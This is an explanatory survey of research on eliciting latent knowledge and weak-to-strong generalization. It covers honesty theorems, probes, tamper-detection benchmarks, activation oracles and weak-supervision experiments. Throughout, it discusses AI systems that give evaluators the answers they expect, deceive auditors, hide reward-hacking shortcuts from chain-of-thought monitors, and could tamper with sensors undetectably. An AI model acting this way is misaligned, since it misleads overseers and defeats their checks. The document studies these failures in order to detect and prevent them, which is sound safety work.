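The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were all meant to make training favor an honest reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training without any such preference can fail, even when feedback is plentiful and contains no mistakes. An older result about inferring human values suggests that adding a general preference for simplicity may not be enough.

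### Honest and truthful answers

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, the AI system's decisions, and the reward, and whose arrows show what affects what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the system sees that fact before it decides.

In one of their examples, an AI system reads a piece of code and answers whether it is correct. The diagram has four main nodes:

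- Y: whether the code really is correct
- D: the system's answer
- E: a human engineer's verdict
- U: the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise

If the engineer has to judge the code by reading it, they can't observe Y directly, so Y is latent for them. The reward can then depend on Y only through the engineer's verdict.

An answer D is truthful if it equals Y, and honest if it is the value of Y that the system considers most probable, given what it has seen. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will honestly make a wrong call about once in a hundred calls. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen took bribes may honestly overrule a correct report.

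Developers usually can't reward honesty directly, because they can't read a system's beliefs. But if they could always reward true answers, the system would do best by giving its best guess, which is the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues also prove that the honest answer and the true answer are the same for a capable enough system whose observations settle the question. Their proof uses a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. The closer the agent comes to the maximum possible reward, the smaller the errors in its model. Once the agent puts more than half its probability on the true answer, its best guess is correct.

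This theorem covers almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision doesn't change the facts that determine the reward. Answering a question about code meets the second condition, but guarding a diamond doesn't.

### If the engineer makes mistakes in training

A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution in some set, such as all the kinds of code used in training. The first of the two main theorems is that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. Such an agent gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give, even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator to any source of feedback.

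A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the evaluator is an engineer who misses a certain kind of bug 60% of the time. An agent that spots the bug gets an average reward of 0.6 for answering "correct" and 0.4 for answering "incorrect", so the dishonest answer is optimal. If the engineer misses the bug 40% of the time, the honest answer is optimal, so occasional random mistakes don't make dishonesty optimal in this theorem.

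The theorem requires the agent to be exactly optimal. If the 60% bug appears in 1% of the training examples, an honest agent loses an average of only 0.002 points per question. Real training might stop at such an agent, although a small disadvantage can determine the outcome when there are many labels.

### If the engineer makes no mistakes in training

Now suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss subtle bugs that somebody planted on purpose. The second theorem has four conditions:

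1. The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The simulator would label code with the planted bugs as correct.

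The proof treats this as goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting, but its behavior is better explained as pursuing some reward than as following a fixed policy with no goal. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This would have been the wrong goal if the trainers had wanted lines, but nothing in training distinguished the line's color from its shape.

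Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the unknown values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" The examples fit both a rule of asking only when necessary and a rule of always asking something first. Shah and colleagues attribute which of two such solutions a model learns to inductive biases and to chance, such as the random starting weights.

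Friedl and colleagues use a stricter definition. The agent must be optimal for the training objective on every training distribution. On the new distributions, it must be optimal for some other objective and perform very badly on the original one. Requiring exact optimality makes proofs easier, but few real systems are exactly optimal for any objective.

The proof uses two objectives, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, so the same behavior is optimal for both objectives there. An agent that is optimal for agreement everywhere is therefore also optimal for truth on the training distributions, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. This agent gives false answers where the evaluator is wrong.

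"Misgeneralization" is a slightly odd name for this, because training rewarded agreement with the evaluator, and the simulator pursues exactly that. The honest agent departs from what the developers rewarded, in the way they hoped it would.

### What "indifferent" leaves open

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may produce either. Because the definition concerns what the developers know, a strategy that produced an honest agent every time would still count as indifferent if they had no grounds for expecting that. So the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce the simulator.

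With the definition spelled out, the result is close to a tautology. If training may produce any agent that performs perfectly, and the simulator does, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a guarantee of honesty would have to add.

The title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, overstates this result, as does the abstract, which states that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. The abstract omits the condition of indifference, without which there is an easy counterexample. If a model is already honest and capable, and the training algorithm leaves any model with a perfect score unchanged, the result is certain to be honest even though training uses only feedback about behavior. The developers would, however, have to know that the model was honest to begin with.

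The theorem therefore doesn't refute the conjecture that honest reporting is simpler. If the conjecture were true, and developers knew that training favors the simpler solution, their strategy would not be indifferent. The theorem also doesn't apply to developers who use evidence from inside the model. It shows that developers without such knowledge or evidence can't be certain of getting an honest agent, however accurate their training labels are.

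Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true model, and that the developers' questions refer to those variables unambiguously. These assumptions set aside the hardest part of the original problem, in which the predictor may track atoms while people ask about diamonds. They do little to weaken the impossibility result, since a strategy that fails in this easier setting can't be trusted in a harder one. But the encouraging result, that a capable agent's honest answers are true, depends on them, because if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

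### How much behavior can reveal

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that more testing doesn't remove the difficulty if a system can tell when it is being tested. This result also assumes a condition much like indifference, namely that some of the hypotheses under consideration agree on every test and differ elsewhere.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behavior can still narrow the possibilities, though it may not settle what a system would do in a new situation. In one example, a medical AI system has learned the exact effects of two treatments on patients' health and blood pressure. Its developers want to know which treatment it would choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the disease fit all the system's experience equally well. In one model,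 the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The developers can't tell from the system's past behavior which model it has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it would choose.

The data do limit what the system can believe. It could consider the second treatment at most 80 percentage points better than the first, or at most 40 points worse. In other cases the limits are tight enough to rule out a dangerous choice, especially when the new situation was already common in training. This guarantee is weaker than honesty, but it may be enough for some uses. It assumes that the developers know what the system is trying to maximize.

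### Values under a preference for simplicity

When behavior fits several hypotheses equally well, the obvious response is to have the learner prefer simpler ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a learner with this bias that must infer what a person wants from what the person does.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person with a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The policy results from a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behavior if p(R) = π.

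Any reward function at all belongs to some compatible pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and always output π. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the learner knows π completely. Ordinarily one would hope that simplicity rules out such contrived explanations, but three of them are very simple:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
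|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for others | Wants exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for others | Always does the worst thing possible |

A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. Under the second explanation in the table, the student wanted to miss the deadline.

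The proof that these explanations are simple goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair, and call its length K bits.
2. Apply its planner to its reward. This produces π and takes only a short extra program.
3. Turn π into one of the three pairs in the table, which takes another short program.
4. Each of the three therefore has a length of at most K + c bits, where c covers the extra steps.

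A similar construction reverses the reward in any explanation. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R) and takes only a few more bits to describe. So every sensible account of what somebody wants has a counterpart of nearly the same length in which they want the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if it keeps c small, and they acknowledge that a contrived language could make the intended pair the shortest. They also show that counting running time as well as length doesn't single out the intended pair, though for two of the three explanations this result requires a planner that can read the reward's source code.

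The proof doesn't rule out that the 2^(-length) prior strongly favors the intended pair, because pairs that are "nearly as short" can still differ greatly in probability. If the intended pair were the shortest and c were 20, the prior could favor it over each of the three by about a million to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much longer, mainly because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to include the resulting payments, while the intended pair also has to separate the bias from the taste for chocolate. One weakness of this argument is that a long explanation can still be the shortest one available, as the true laws of physics might be. But the conjecture seems likely, because there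 is little reason to think that the brain keeps its goals and its planning in separate parts that a short program could describe.

In Friedl's theorem, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator would give different answers about the planted bugs, so a few correct labels on those bugs would distinguish them. No observation of behavior can distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's compatible pairs of planner and reward, because they predict the same behavior everywhere. The results also differ in what they assume about bias. Friedl's theorem concerns developers who know of no useful bias in training, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has a definite bias that may favor the wrong answer. A guarantee therefore needs a bias specifically toward the intended solution.

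### Extra assumptions and internal evidence

People do infer one another's wishes, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. An AI system could start from such assumptions too.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used simulated demonstrators that moved around small grids looking for rewards, some of them with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network learned together how the demonstrators planned and what rewards they sought. When the network started out as a nearly optimal planner, acting on the rewards it inferred earned 86% of the maximum on average. Without that starting point, the figure was 3%. Yet the network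 that inferred rewards so poorly was better at predicting what the demonstrators would do in new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72%, against 64% for the other network.

The assumption worked well partly because most of these demonstrators were fairly competent. Real people may be further from optimal, and in less regular ways. Giving the network the true rewards for some of the tasks worked about as well, at 90%, but that requires somebody to know those rewards.

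For honesty, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid tying a model to one evaluator. It trains the model under oversight of varying quality, which encourages the model to represent the quality of oversight separately from the truth. In deployment, it relies on the model's own idea of an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator was available in training, so the method still assumes that the model will extrapolate in the right direction.

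The other option is to examine how a system makes its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting confidently. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she estimates her chances from her cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls when they are below 50%, she wants to lose to him. Both procedures lead her to call, but anyone who could read the one she used would know which goal she had.

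This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable labeled "chance of winning" might track something else, and neither brains nor neural networks come with labels. The same problem arises for researchers who try to read a model's knowledge from its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. A signal that matches the truth on every example they can check may represent what a human evaluator would believe rather than the truth.

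## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

Most experiments on honest reporting use a probe, a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input. The usual kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it is about as simple as a reporter can be. Experimenters train the probe on questions they can answer, then test it on questions where the model's own output is wrong. If the probe still gives the right answer, it is behaving like a direct translator. But experimenters can only check the answer if they use facts that people already know or secrets that they planted in the model themselves.

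### Searching for truth without labels

Labels carry human mistakes into training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by doing without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no". A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, and training minimizes

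[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question.

A probe that always reports the truth has a loss of zero. So does a probe that reports the beliefs of a character in the text, provided the character has an opinion on every question, because "Alice would say yes" and "Alice would say no" are also opposites. Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that CCS can learn other salient features, including a simulated character's opinion.

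### Models that make mistakes on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose mistakes they controlled. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66.

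They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Two kinds of probe fit the training examples equally well, one that reports the right answer and one that reports whatever the model is about to output. The right answer and the model's output are the same when Alice is in the prompt but often differ when Bob is.

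The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's own answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on the right answers to Alice's questions averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75% of the gap between those two averages. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. CCS recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, as the method was meant to be used.

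A probe needs to do much better than chance to be impressive here. Fabien Roger had found that some probes with random weights score well once someone uses a few labels to decide which end of the scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues therefore tried ten million random probes and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common.

Their most interesting finding is that a probe's answers depended on which layer it read. Probes on the middle layers usually still reported the right answer when the name changed to Bob. Probes trained on the same examples but reading later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, including its mistakes. To choose a layer without using any of Bob's questions, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule worked for these models, but it is an inductive bias that the experimenters supplied,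 and nothing in the training examples favored it.

Recovery also improved with the capability of the base model. This is encouraging, but the Game of Life counterexample is a reason to expect trouble only when a predictor has moved far beyond human concepts, and a 12-billion-parameter model trained on human text probably hasn't.

A more basic problem with reading these results as evidence of honest reporting is that Alice is never wrong, so a probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would pass every test as easily as one that had learned the truth. The models may well contain such a signal. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers and moved them to Alice's prompts, those probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that the models compute both characters' answers whichever name appears. The experiment shows that a probe can recover an answer that differs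 from the model's output, but it can't show that a probe would still report the truth where the people who labeled its training data were mistaken. Fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers to Alice's hard questions, which overseers couldn't do for questions they can't answer themselves.

### Sensors that can be fooled

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closer to the original diamond problem. In the first of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and a robber and a protector each run code that may change it. Three measurements serve as the camera, checking the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and all three readings still look fine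 because the protector's code has rewritten the functions that report shine and description.

Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the readings. They then tried to turn it into a detector of missing diamonds using 5,000 trusted examples, in which the readings were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples all three readings were wrongly positive, but the detector's training data had no labels marking which ones. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one.

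One of their baselines is the naive strategy Christiano described in 2021: train on cases people are sure about and hope that the result carries over. Four other techniques beat the baselines on the diamond data. One of them looks for failed tampering. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably tampered with the sensors, so a probe can learn from such cases to recognize successful tampering. This may be very useful for safety, but it depends on failed attempts being common, and it doesn't require a reporter that answers questions truthfully. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four techniques nearly matched a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they fell well short of it.

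The second dataset contains GPT-4-written stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. Some of the systems earn the money and others plan to deceive the auditor. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so they rated fake profits above real ones more often than not. A probe trained on the true answers was close to perfect, so the information was available.

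This is the clearest failure of the naive strategy in any of these experiments, and it happened in a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, where honest reporting ought to be easy. But it isn't a clean refutation. There were only about 420 trusted stories, all in very simple language, and Roger and colleagues deliberately filled the untrusted ones with profitable crimes such as hacking and forgery, which look like tampering but aren't. The experiment also used GPT-4's opinion of how each story would turn out as the truth. And a probe that perfectly predicted the auditor's findings would score 0.5, since the auditor accepts real and fake profits alike. The probes may have learned something other than the truth or the auditor's view, a possibility that a comparison between two reporters leaves out.

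Two of the techniques helped somewhat on the third dataset. On the fourth, where the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique beat the simplest baselines, though the model was also poor at predicting the test results. None of the datasets includes a system under pressure to evade the detector. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand, and a system rewarded for avoiding detection might find ways to tamper that leave no trace.

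### How much depends on the wording

A probe's result may also depend heavily on the prompts the experimenter wrote. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by averaging the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

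Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, used each of the 36 pairs with the same tasks, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with about 0.37 for directions built with different wordings.

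The wording of the prompt was enough to change a scientific conclusion. Across four models from the Qwen2.5 family, one wording gave a correlation of +0.94 between a model's size and its apparent awareness of testing, and another gave −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this trend, and Noël could reproduce either result by changing the prompt. Adding more test questions would not have settled the disagreement, but trying more wordings would have helped.

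Researchers often build truth probes by the same subtraction, with true and false statements in place of the two kinds of prompt. Noël's measurements don't show that truth probes are equally fragile, and some evidence suggests they are sturdier. In one test, Mallen and colleagues mixed ten or more question formats together on a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, but a simple difference of averages stayed at 74%. The labels used to compute that difference seem to have kept the probe from following the wording. Still, researchers who claim to have found a model's representation of truth should report how many wordings they tried.

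### Asking about activations in plain language

A probe answers one fixed question, but the reporter in the diamond example is supposed to answer any question. The closest thing to such a reporter is an activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one in *Activation Oracles* by fine-tuning a language model to accept activations from another copy of itself as part of its input. A user can give the oracle activations from a conversation and ask, in ordinary English, what the model that produced them was trying to do.

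They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on models with planted secrets. The best-known kind comes from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word was not in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. Cywiński and colleagues recovered the word both by examining the model's internals and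 by methods that used only its output.

On a set of 20 such models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so these results show substantial generalization. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, they did worse than a method that doesn't use activations. That method has the model complete a message that begins "The secret is...", and the model sometimes fills in the secret.

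An oracle can also cheat in a way that resembles human simulation. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and work out the answer for itself, as a person reading the conversation would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting, so that it has direct access to the model's internal states. But a persona that can reason for itself could presumably cheat in the same way.

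Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that an oracle can't pass by reconstructing the input text. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favorite food, and gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". With open models, the oracles got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for a model that had no oracle training. The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts. The oracles evidently got some information that wasn't in the text, but they missed most of the facts the models could give when asked. This may be partly because a model doesn't retrieve Maria Silva's favorite food until it is asked about it, in which case the activations wouldn't contain it.

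At 21% accuracy, about four out of five answers are wrong, and the oracle doesn't indicate which. An experimenter who knows the secret word can tolerate that, but it would be a serious problem for a question nobody can check, because a confident false answer would look just like a true one. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that each of their models had one narrow change, whereas real training changes many things at once.

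### Training pressure on written reasoning

Researchers planted the secrets or mistakes in all of these models, whereas a training run at Google provides evidence about something a model did without being set up to do it. Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch shortcuts, which are solutions that earn reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that estimates what happens when training acts on the written reasoning as well as the answer. Google based the estimate on a small run it had already carried out.

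The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. However, the run with that pressure was a single small one that did not contribute to any released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

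The result is a mild, real example of what Friedl and colleagues proved about optimal agents. The grader apparently gave higher scores to reasoning without signs of cheating, and the model learned to produce more of it. The result doesn't bear on the conjecture that honesty is the simpler solution, because that conjecture is about training that treats honest and dishonest reporters alike, and this training seems to have rewarded leaving things out.

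Developers can also put this kind of pressure on a model by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. People outside the company can't easily tell how much this changed what the model writes. Developers who rely on written reasoning as an honest report therefore have to be sure of their training records as well as their theory of why the reasoning would be honest.

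### Whether anyone has tested the conjecture

So far, these experiments have illustrated the conjecture more than they have tested it. They do test whether an honest reporter exists and whether ordinary methods can find it, both of which the conjecture requires. A very simple honest reporter often exists for questions people can answer, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. If the results had been the opposite, there would be serious doubt about the conjecture.

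These experiments don't show whether honesty is simpler than imitating a fallible judge. None of them measured the length of either kind of reporter, and most had no fallible judge to imitate. Alice makes no mistakes, and the Taboo game has no evaluator who believes the secret word is something else. The tampering datasets come closest to having a fallible judge, since their sensors are right in the trusted examples and wrong in some of the others. The naive strategy did poorly on those datasets.

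The quirky models would make a better test if they also learned the answers of a third character, Carol, who gets the easy questions right and makes typical human mistakes on the hard ones. Labels on the easy questions would then match both the truth and Carol's answers, and the hard questions would show which of the two each probe had learned. Experimenters could repeat this at several model sizes to see whether the share of probes that learn the truth rises or falls.

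Even this test would use answers that people know. A model's training text is full of correct statements about arithmetic and geography, and a signal in the model may track the truth about those subjects partly because such statements are so common. No one has written about facts that only the model has worked out, so a probe that succeeds on arithmetic might find no such signal for those facts.

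## The conjecture that strong models generalize beyond weak supervision

Most of the probes in these experiments learned from correct labels, but people who supervise a more capable AI system will get some labels wrong, often without knowing which.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reason to expect that such a system could do better than its labels. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked for. Its supervisor only has to show it which concept to apply, not teach it the concept, and labels with some mistakes may be good enough for that. The conjecture is that a strong model trained on weak labels will learn the task its supervisor had in mind, rather than learn to predict the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, as a human simulator does.

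### Capability, behavior and honesty

Evidence for one reading of this conjecture is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Suppose a supervisor reviews code and always misses a certain security flaw. If a model trained on the supervisor's labels classifies code with that flaw as unsafe, training on weak labels has recovered a capability. If a model trained on the supervisor's approval writes code without the flaw, even though the supervisor would have approved either version, it has adopted the intended behavior. If it writes flawed code but tells the supervisor about the flaw, it has reported honestly.

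A model could have the capability without the other two, since the ability to spot flaws also helps in hiding them. Nearly all the experiments measure capability, by the share of correct answers on a classification task.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It compares the supervisor, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels (the student), and the same strong model trained on correct labels (the ceiling):

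PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 60%. It is zero if the student only matches its supervisor, and negative if the student does worse.

Students with similar performance gap recovered (PGR) can differ widely in accuracy. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the same 14-billion-parameter model recovered 46% of the gap on science questions under one supervisor and 45% under a better one, but its accuracy was 78% in the first case and 88% in the second. PGR is also an average, so a student could recover 95% of the gap and make all its remaining mistakes on the one kind of question its supervisor can't judge, which is where a guarantee of honesty would matter most.

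### The OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels.

On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In the third task, reward modeling, the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which is discouraging because developers use reward models to train other models.

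Students did much better on the language tasks with a confidence loss, which trains them partly on their own answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. The method rounds the student's answer up to 1 and, with equal weights, averages it with the label:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

The label alone would have pulled the student toward "no", but the new target keeps it at "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. The method therefore assumes the conjecture, and it will reinforce the student's mistakes wherever the conjecture fails.

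For reward modeling, they tried to make the concept more salient, meaning more prominent in what the model represents. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a real supervisor couldn't provide.

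Training a model on weak labels can also make the correct answers easier to read from its activations. Linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. This fits the idea that training on flawed labels can help bring out a concept the model already has.

But the students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited weak labels, a student flexible enough to fit them would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero, so the conjecture can't be true for every amount of training.

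### How easily a student can copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman system. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, because they learn from human text, whereas the GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting smaller models. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, but this is encouraging only if human mistakes are equally hard to copy.

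To test how much copying the supervisor matters, the researchers made copying easy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones. Students then far outperformed their labels because the mistakes had no pattern to learn.

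The other difference is that the pretraining text already contained human answers to many of the questions, which also limits the experiments with probes. As a partial check, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a vision model that had seen no labels in pretraining. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%. Students can evidently improve on their supervisors without having seen labeled answers in pretraining.

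*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test with people as the weak supervisors. The task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, which pretrained models do far better than people. Prompting a model with people's guesses did not draw out its full ability.

### Whether the student already has the concept

If weak labels only point to a concept, they should be of little use to a student that doesn't have it yet. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of two models saved during pretraining, 154 of one and 317 of the other. Each model had about seven billion parameters. One-billion-parameter models supervised the copies on judging which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies did no better than their supervisors. Later copies did better, although their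 accuracy eventually leveled off and fluctuated.

Students also did better when a linear probe could already extract the right answer from their activations. In one setting, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. This is weaker support for the conjecture than it appears, because Yao and colleagues froze each student and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Such a student can use only what a linear layer can extract, so a close relationship was almost guaranteed.

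Having the intended concept may not be enough if another concept is more prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) studied methods that use either no labels or correct labels on much easier questions. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up each statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. None was reliable when another feature was more salient than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no definite answer.

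A supervisor may also want something that no model would predict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses the hypothetical example of someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A method without labels did no better than chance at predicting which of two poems this person would choose. A few labels would probably have been enough to fix this, since "mentions the sun" is an easy concept. A concept such as honesty is harder because the labels also fit another, more salient concept.

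### Worse and better supervisors

People may also have to label situations unlike any they know. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

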